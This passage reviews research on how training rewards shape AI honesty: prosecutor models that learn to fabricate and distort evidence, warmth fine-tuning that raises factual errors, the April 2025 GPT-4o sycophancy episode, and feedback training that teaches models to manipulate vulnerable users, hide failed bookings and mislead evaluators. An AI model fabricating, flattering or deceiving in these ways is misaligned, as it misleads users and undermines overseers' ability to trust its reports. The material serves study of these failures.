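where the format score encouraged the model to lay out its answer correctly. Nothing in the reward depended on honesty, although the prompt did tell the prosecutor, "Be honest about what you present." A neutral juror began with a belief in guilt of 0.5 and a stubborn one with 0.1, so the largest possible belief shift for a stubborn juror was 0.9.

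After 100 training steps, the average shift for the stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86 with the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Almost every game against the stubborn juror now contained at least one fabrication, as did 73% of games when the 4-billion-parameter model trained against the neutral juror. Fabrication also increased in two tasks the models had not trained on: selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

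One case concerned two men charged with stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913. It also distorted real evidence by claiming that only one defendant could enter the room where the bag was hidden, although the key was on the outside of the door. It then pressured the juror, in the way described earlier, by claiming that the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%.

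### Which strategies moved the juror

Wei and colleagues sorted the tactics into 42 strategies to find out which were associated with success, and labelled 11 of the strategies misaligned. These 11 include false information, distortion of real evidence, threats and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to believe). The other 31 include logical argument and expert endorsement, but also time pressure and playing to confirmation bias, so the line between acceptable and unacceptable persuasion is partly a matter of judgement.

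Some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, so simply comparing games with and without a strategy would be misleading. The team therefore adjusted both the juror's final belief and the record of whether a strategy appeared for the average effect of each case and each combination of prompt and model, then correlated what remained. A positive correlation means that the juror tended to end up more convinced than expected in games where the prosecutor used the strategy more than expected.

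Across 8,800 games, false information, distortion and belief coercion had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's belief. Training had also increased these strategies the most. But logical argument was positively correlated with belief too, as was anchoring (giving the juror an early point of reference). The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so a model could raise it by either means. The correlations don't prove that any strategy caused the shift in belief, since a prosecutor that fabricates evidence may also argue more forcefully in other ways.

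The team also tested whether the models could recognize their own fabrications. It collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three checkpoints, taken before training, halfway through and at the end, and asked every checkpoint whether each claim was true according to the evidence. It posed the question both in isolation and in the middle of the trial, while the model was playing the prosecutor. If the model wrongly accepted a claim, it had probably failed to notice the fabrication, but if it rejected the claim, deception was possible.

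As training went on, the fabrications became more blatant, meaning that any given checkpoint recognized later ones more easily than earlier ones. Training also weakened the models' ability to recognize fabrications, since later checkpoints did worse than earlier ones on the same set of claims. Models made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications came from both deception and hallucination. The test can't determine which of these produced a particular fabrication, because a model that rejects a false claim when asked about it may not have checked the claim while writing it.

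### Remedies and their costs

The mildest remedy was a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and banned the misaligned ones. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on 614 sets of arguments in which the judge model had found no misaligned strategy. When GPT-5.4-mini supplied the arguments, the reductions were 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one.

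Neither remedy held up well once reinforcement learning began. The reward still depended on belief shift, and the models soon returned to misaligned strategies. Those given demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better. In some games, the model acknowledged the ban in its written reasoning and then broke it in its argument.

Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. The team subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the judge model found in a game:

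new reward = old reward − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

The table gives the changes for the 4-billion-parameter model, followed by those for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Reward and preparation | Belief shift | Misaligned strategies per game |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | +76%, +132% | more than +25% for both |
| Penalty, with the longer prompt | +27%, +26% | −57%, −55% |
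| Penalty, with the longer prompt and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | +31%, +49% | −72%, −61% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the runs with a penalty lasted 200 steps instead of 100. They still show that training could make a model both more persuasive and better behaved, though persuasiveness rose much less than it did without the penalty. Adding the demonstrations to the penalty and longer prompt improved both results, so some of the lost persuasiveness was avoidable. With this combination, the small models balanced persuasiveness and good behavior about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

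These runs used the same kind of reinforcement learning on the same court cases, yet misaligned strategies became less common. Training on trials alone therefore can't explain the earlier increase, which more likely came from a reward that counted only belief shift.

The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced false or distorted evidence, perhaps partly because of its design. An invented letter that raises the juror's final belief from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the reward, and the penalty subtracts only 0.3. More fabrications in the same game add no further penalty, because it counts types of strategy and not individual claims. A penalty for each false claim might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

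The last remedy trained the models to recognize fabrications while they continued to learn persuasion. The examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and claims the models had invented. Recognition became almost perfect, but the models used about as many misaligned strategies per game as those trained for belief shift alone. The penalty improved conduct without significantly improving recognition. A model that can spot a false claim may still use it when that raises the reward.

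### A language model as juror and judge

The simulated juror makes it practical to run the experiment thousands of times, but unlike a human listener, it was told in its prompt that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true. It therefore had little reason to doubt an invented witness, which made fabrication an unusually easy way to earn reward. People in the political experiments could doubt what they read, which may be one reason why ordering a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive there. The large increase in fabrication shows that this reward can train a model to fabricate, but it doesn't show that the trained models would convince people as well as they convinced the juror.

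The results don't depend entirely on one juror. When the team replaced it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the remedies showed similar trade-offs, and a Qwen3 prosecutor with 14 billion parameters behaved much like the smaller ones. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also a language model, so it may share some of the original juror's weaknesses.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also judged which strategies the prosecutor had used. In the penalty runs, it supplied both the training reward and the evaluation, so the lower counts may partly reflect misaligned arguments that it missed. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, though seeing the verdicts first may have raised agreement. The games came from untrained models and models trained with the penalty, so the review didn't cover the models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most.

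## Warmth and factual accuracy

Developers often train chatbots to sound warm because many people turn to them for comfort and company as well as information. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that five models made more factual errors after such training. A second team also measured losses in accuracy, but argues that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning on unsuitable material, whatever its tone.

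### What counts as warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intent and see it as trustworthy, friendly and sociable. The definition comes from social psychology, which treats warmth as one of the main dimensions on which people judge each other. The definition describes the user's impression, so it doesn't require the model to feel anything.

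Warmth overlaps with empathy, politeness and sycophancy. In the earlier example, a parent wants to give a child with a cold some leftover antibiotics. An empathetic answer recognises the parent's fear and responds to it. A polite answer avoids giving offence but can still be distant. A sycophantic answer agrees that the antibiotics will help, and it can do so without warmth, as in a curt "yes, give them". A warm answer can instead explain gently why they won't work.

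These traits are harder to separate in training data. To produce warm examples, the team asked a language model to be empathetic and reassuring, write informally, use the word "we" and validate the user's feelings. Validating a feeling is different from validating a belief, but a model may learn to do both from the same examples.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

The examples came from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The team picked 1,617 conversations, balanced across factual, creative, technical and other kinds of request. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 answers in the voice of a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep every fact unchanged. The team compared 50 rewrites with the originals and used the full set for supervised fine-tuning of five models: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

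To check that the training had worked, the team used a score based on how much more likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". The scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the data, and human raters also found the new models warmer.

The accuracy tests required free-text answers, which GPT-4o marked as right or wrong. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA (medical exam questions), 8.4 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 5.4 on a set of questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA (general knowledge). The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for differences between models and tests. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the relative increase averaged about 60% across the tests. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy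 and increase sycophancy* (2026), a short public summary, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models dismiss the idea, but a warm one might reply that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

The team then added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.24 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

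In another version, the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Both kinds of model then made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7 points without the false belief, so only about 4 points reflect extra sycophancy.

### Why the headline range is higher than the average

The paper's summary says that errors rose by 10 to 30 points, although the average rise on plain questions was below 10. The range fits only some combinations of model and message. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives the rise in errors for each, in percentage points across the four tests:

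| Model | Plain question | Sadness | False belief | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The full breakdown covers 90 combinations of model and message type. Errors rose by 10 points or more in about a third of them, mostly with Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's increase stayed below about 9 points in every combination. When messages expressed sadness, the increase was much larger for Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but smaller for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. A developer therefore can't use the headline range or the average to predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

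### Ruling out other explanations

If fine-tuning had damaged the models generally, their scores should also have fallen on unrelated tests. Ibrahim and colleagues found that four of the five models scored about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and GSM8K, an arithmetic test. Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so general damage remains a possible explanation for that model. All five refused harmful requests at about the same rate as before, so weaker safety behaviour is an unlikely cause.

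The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, which left less room for correct information. But the error rate still rose by 6.99 points after the team adjusted for length, so length explains little of the loss of accuracy.

In the most informative check, the team rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the kind of message, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made consistently fewer errors than the warm ones. For the two open models, the warm and cold versions used the same conversations and training settings, so neither the choice of conversations nor fine-tuning itself can explain the difference.

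But the cold rewrite isn't a neutral control, because a direct style may itself improve accuracy. The preprint reports that Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training, which suggests that this is a real possibility. Part of the gap between the warm and cold models may therefore be a benefit of directness. That benefit could also hide harm from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on these conversations lowered accuracy by 5 points and a direct style raised it by 5, the cold model would score the same as the original, and fine-tuning would look harmless.

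Finally, the team asked for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, without changing the weights. Accuracy often fell here too, though by less and not consistently. On plain questions, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell 4.1 points and Llama-70B's rose 4.4. The drops were usually larger when users stated a false belief. Forgetting during fine-tuning can't explain these drops, since this test involved no fine-tuning.

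The scoring may have distorted the results because it left out refusals on every test except the one on conspiracy theories. The original Llama-70B declined to answer about 630 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version declined only 50. If the extra questions that the warm model answered were hard, they would have raised its error rate. They make up less than 5% of the prompts, so the effect is probably small.

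### The same conversations without the warmth

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral control. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data at a larger scale (15,870 conversations) and made three versions. The "no-tone" version kept ChatGPT's original answers. The warm version used the rewriting instructions from the earlier study. The adaptive version was direct for facts, mathematics and code; firm when correcting users' mistakes; professional for medical and legal matters; and warm for personal or emotional ones.

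The team fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version. These are the scores on three of its eleven tests, where 1 is perfect:

| Model and test | Before | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama, MASK honesty | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
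| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, MASK honesty | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MASK honesty | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Llama's 9-point loss on TruthfulQA between the first and third columns does not appear to come from warmth, because the no-tone model lost just as much. In seven of the nine rows, the warm model did at least as well as the no-tone one. The exceptions are the TriviaQA scores for Llama and Qwen3, each 4 points lower with warmth. TriviaQA requires an exact match with a reference answer, so style may explain part of the drop, as with DROP earlier. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from a mismatch between long, meandering ShareGPT conversations and short test questions.

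The no-tone control also has a weakness, because only the warm answers went through a rewriting step. They may therefore differ from the original answers in clarity or correctness as well as tone. If rewriting improved the answers, it could have hidden some of the accuracy lost by training for warmth.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The experiments differ in several ways that affect the result:

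| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, ShareGPT | Shi and colleagues, task-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training material | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass | 4,803 examples, one pass |
| Learning rate (open models) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Three of about 8 billion | Three of about 8 billion |
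| Comparison versions | Cold | No-tone, adaptive | Adaptive |
| TruthfulQA format | Free text | Choice of two answers | Choice of two answers |

Shi and colleagues' ShareGPT models processed about five times as many conversations as the earlier models, at twice the learning rate, so they may have suffered general damage that those models largely avoided. That would fit the results for Qwen-32B, which lost about 1 point on plain questions after cold training but almost 10 after warm training.

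The tests also measure different things. Two-option questions test whether a model can identify the true answer, while free-text questions test whether it will give that answer in its own words. A model that has learned to avoid contradicting people could score as well as before on the first kind of test but worse on the second.

Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions from ten of their tests. These remarks lowered Llama's TriviaQA score by 4 points before any fine-tuning and by 5 after warm training on the task-matched data, so warmth hardly increased the effect of emotion. In the earlier results for Llama-8B, by contrast, sadness widened a negligible gap to 13 points. The training data, test formats and remarks all differed, and any of these could explain the different results.

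### Task-matched data and adaptive tone

Shi and colleagues built their task-matched data from prompts in mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety and mental health, along with some designed to elicit sycophancy. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, once warmly and once in the tone assigned to the prompt's source. In the second, adaptive version, only the mental-health prompts, about 17% of the total, received warm answers.

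After warmth training on this material, Llama still scored 0.74 on TruthfulQA and 0.66 on TriviaQA. The training data included no examples from either test, so direct practice can't explain the stable scores. This is good evidence that a model can become somewhat warmer without losing much factual knowledge.

This result is weaker evidence that matching the data to the tasks prevented the damage, because the amount of training also changed. With 4,803 examples instead of 15,870, the models received about 150 updates instead of about 500. They also gained less warmth. On CounselBench, which rates the empathy of mental-health advice from 1 to 5, Llama rose from 3.47 to 4.28 after warm ShareGPT training but only to 3.61 after warm task-matched training, and Qwen3's rating fell. The models may have kept some of their accuracy because they learned less warmth.

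The scores for MASK honesty are harder to reconcile with the paper's title:

| Model | Before | Warm, task-matched | Adaptive, task-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one prompt, for example, the model is told to write a persuasive article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. After being trained for warmth, Llama could still pick out true answers on TruthfulQA, but it was much more willing to argue for something it had identified as false. Similarly, in the earlier study, general knowledge mostly survived but answers to users got worse.

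All three models were less honest after warm training than before it or after adaptive-tone training. The warm and adaptive versions used the same prompts and writer, so the 15-point difference for Llama probably comes from tone. That difference may overstate the harm from warmth, because the adaptive data also included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which could have taught honesty directly. Training on a no-tone version of the task-matched data would have helped separate these effects, but the team didn't do this. MASK is also a small test of 125 prompts, and its scores can change a lot in either direction. Qwen3's score, for example, doubled after every kind of ShareGPT training.

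Adaptive tone had drawbacks too. On the task-matched data, it lowered Llama's coding score from 0.43 to 0.32 and its TruthfulQA score from 0.74 to 0.71. Six automatic evaluators rated the empathy of the original, warm and adaptive versions of each model, and the warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. A developer who chooses an adaptive model over a warm one therefore gives up some warmth, and sometimes other abilities, in return for more honesty under pressure.

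The team's experiments with system prompts also suggest that warmth itself can reduce factual accuracy. Compared with a plain prompt, a prompt asking for warmth on every subject lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score from 0.74 to 0.58 and its MedQA score from 0.55 to 0.43. But its arithmetic score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it organise its answers. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects raised its TruthfulQA score to 0.80.

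Evidence on safety also suggests that how much training for warmth degrades other traits depends on the training examples. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) fine-tuned models on disagreeable user messages paired with warm, calming replies. The models stayed warm but became less likely to produce harmful answers.

### A style change with a neutral control

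*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) studies a different style and shows how much a neutral control can matter. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter Korean answers with fewer lists and headings, and trained a control on the unedited answers to the same 519 prompts. Han trained each version three times and tested whether the models responded that they didn't know when the information given wasn't enough to answer a question about social groups.

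The original model wrongly chose an answer to 18.6% of these questions. Style training raised that rate by an average of 0.82 percentage points, while neutral training lowered it by 1.53. The style itself therefore added about 2.3 points, almost three times the increase over the original model. All three style runs had higher rates than all three neutral runs.

Han couldn't identify which feature of the style was responsible. Neutral answers cut to the same length as the styled ones gave a result between those of the styled and original neutral answers. Another version, with short answers that kept their expressions of doubt, gave results that varied too much between runs to interpret. One run raised the figure by 1.7 points and another lowered it by 2.5.

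Style training also reduced, by about 22 points, how often the model volunteered required warnings about investments. When Han told both models how long their answers should be, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points for longer answers and disappeared for short ones. Length could therefore account for most of this loss, although it explained little of the loss in the warmth study. Han could not confirm afterwards that the intended model had produced every answer in the investment test, so this result is less certain than the one on admitting ignorance.

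### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The cheapest useful experiment would add neutral training data to the original warmth study. A language model would rewrite the same 1,617 conversations without changing their tone, and fact-checkers would confirm that the neutral and warm versions were equally accurate. Researchers would then train the same five models on each version, with the same settings and several runs, and repeat the free-text tests with sad messages and false beliefs. If fine-tuning on ShareGPT causes the damage, both versions should raise error rates by about the same amount. If warmth causes it, the neutral models' error rates should stay close to the originals', while the warm models should make more errors, especially when users are sad or mistaken. A result in between would show how much each contributes.

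Researchers could test the claim about mismatched data by repeating the comparison with task-matched conversations, using the same number of examples and training until the models reached the same level of warmth. If the mismatch causes the losses, they should shrink in both the warm and neutral models.

Another version could keep the warm tone but include many examples of kindly worded disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues propose such training data, including replies from skilled therapists, and don't claim that every method of adding warmth reduces accuracy. If this version stayed as warm as the standard one and as accurate as the neutral one, the loss of accuracy would come from what models learn about disagreement from the usual warm examples. In that case, developers could avoid the loss without making their models colder.

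## User approval, engagement and honesty

Companies that run chatbots can easily record whether users like an answer and whether they come back, but can rarely record whether the answer helped them. Training a model on approval and return visits can therefore make it more popular and less honest.

### Approval, engagement and benefit

Approval is a rating of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of 7 or a choice between two answers. Engagement is continued use, which a company can measure by clicks, messages or return visits. Benefit is what the user gains, such as a true belief, a sound decision or a mended friendship.

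Suppose a man skips his sister's birthday dinner to watch football, then asks a chatbot whether she is overreacting. Here are three answers it might give, with invented results:

| Answer | Rating | Messages he sends | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him he did nothing wrong | Thumbs-up | 1 | They still aren't speaking |
| Asks about every old quarrel, one question at a time | None | 40 | They still aren't speaking |
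| Suggests an apology and helps him word it | Thumbs-down | 2 | They have made up |

When a user who should apologise after a quarrel asks a model for advice, a reward based on his ratings favours telling him he did nothing wrong, and a reward based on how many messages he sends favours going over old quarrels. A reward would favour advising him to apologise only if it took account of what happened after the conversation.

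### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

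OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May. It said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted sum shows how an added reward can do this:

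total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × thumbs reward

OpenAI's statements give no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs reward has a weight w of 0.3 and the main reward has the remaining 0.7, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. Raising w to 0.4, with both rewards unchanged, makes the flattering answer score higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

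Results from offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reaction and released the update.

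The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured approval and engagement. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to get good ratings by flattering users would do well in both training and testing.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This may be a better measure of benefit to users than an instant rating, but it is still a form of approval.

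The episode clearly shows a loss, but it is weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused it. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. Neither statement reports a matched control, which would be the same update without the thumbs reward.

### Why agreement earns good ratings

Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that chat models echo users' stated views, and Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how such answers affect the people who receive them.

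In one experiment, 804 people each read one of four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they are in the wrong. In all four, the forum's verdict was that the poster was at fault. Participants then imagined themselves as the poster and read a reply. Some saw GPT-4o's own reply, which took the poster's side, and others saw a version rewritten to agree with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The table shows how the sycophantic group's average answers differed from the other group's:

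| Measure | Reading a dilemma | Discussing a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

These figures come from the preprint. The version published in *Science* in 2026 had more than 2,400 participants, who also preferred the sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

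The claim about bad advice rests mainly on the Reddit dilemmas, where there was an outside verdict to compare the advice with. Nobody judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. The non-sycophantic model in that experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people may have rated it lower for condemning them unfairly. A model that corrected them kindly might have earned better ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that honesty and approval are incompatible.

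Training on a small difference in ratings can have a large effect. People who discussed their own conflicts rated the sycophantic answers about 0.46 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. If a developer used this rating as the reward in the RLHF formula given earlier, with β at 0.5, training would multiply the odds of the model taking the user's side by exp(0.46 / 0.5), or about 2.5. A model that took the user's side 30% of the time before training would do so 52% of the time afterward.

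Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve this, because a large sample averages out random errors but not a preference for agreement that raters share. A more accurate reward model would only learn that preference more precisely. The developer needs information that the ratings lack, such as a fact-check or a report of how things turned out.

### Where models learn to agree

How strongly ratings favour agreement depends on who gives them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers validated the user in three collections of human choices. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less validating than its rival from the share in which it was more validating:

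| Collection | All claims by users | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Many of the positive gaps came from cases where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. The most worrying figure is for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, much as ChatGPT users do with the thumbs buttons. The collections contain different questions, though, so the type of rater may not explain the whole difference.

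Training can make a model much more sycophantic even when sycophantic and honest answers have similar average scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues mathematically that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic but 50% of its top-scoring answers are, training towards the top scores will make it more sycophantic, even if sycophantic and honest answers have the same average score.

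Much of the sycophancy in current models seems to arise before any training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the published checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, another openly documented model. After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

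The result varied with the test as well as the model. Preference training raised the rate at which Tulu 3 sided with a user's stated opinion from 84.8% to 92.0%. Its score fell from 50.9% to 45.1% on a test of whether users could push it into abandoning a correct answer.

These results suggest that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but they don't rule out user ratings as a cause. Olmo 3's preference training treated a large model's answers as better than a small model's, so it provides little evidence about training on human approval. SFT can also pass on the effects of ratings if the models that wrote the example answers had learned to please raters.

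Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge that scored its answers for values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models trained with the same values played down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

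Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When the same team placed a matching user profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, so the new weights may not have caused all the sycophancy that users noticed in April 2025.

### Targeting the users who reward bad advice

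Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the main training signal. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to simulate the users and their ratings, but GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in conversations about risky choices. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, received ratings and trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of comparisons between pairs of answers.

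The experiments covered four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
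| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Since few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, the team repeated the therapy experiment with simulated users who mostly gave sensible ratings. As few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice.

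This split is good evidence that the ratings caused the behaviour. If fine-tuning had just worn away the model's safety training, the model should have given worse advice to everyone. The split also makes the harm hard to detect. If the model gave harmful advice to all of the vulnerable 2% and to nobody else, a test on a representative sample of users would show the rate of harmful advice rising by only 2 percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained on this population scored about the same as before training.

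Neither of the team's two main remedies worked reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to discouraging the user from making one, which the filter was less likely to catch.

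All the users were simulated, and the team wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm, so the experiments can't show how common such users are. They do show that a model can learn to treat such users differently if they exist and something in the conversation identifies them. The effect also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Convincing raters who can't check the answer

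*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people judged the answers of language models. The team trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, it tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the human evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

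Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. RLHF made them more likely to approve the models' work but barely changed how often it was correct:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
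| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators tried. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, since reinforcement learning with a different reward didn't have the same effect.

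However, the story experiments had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model in training received only a short excerpt from the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not determine whether its answers were correct.

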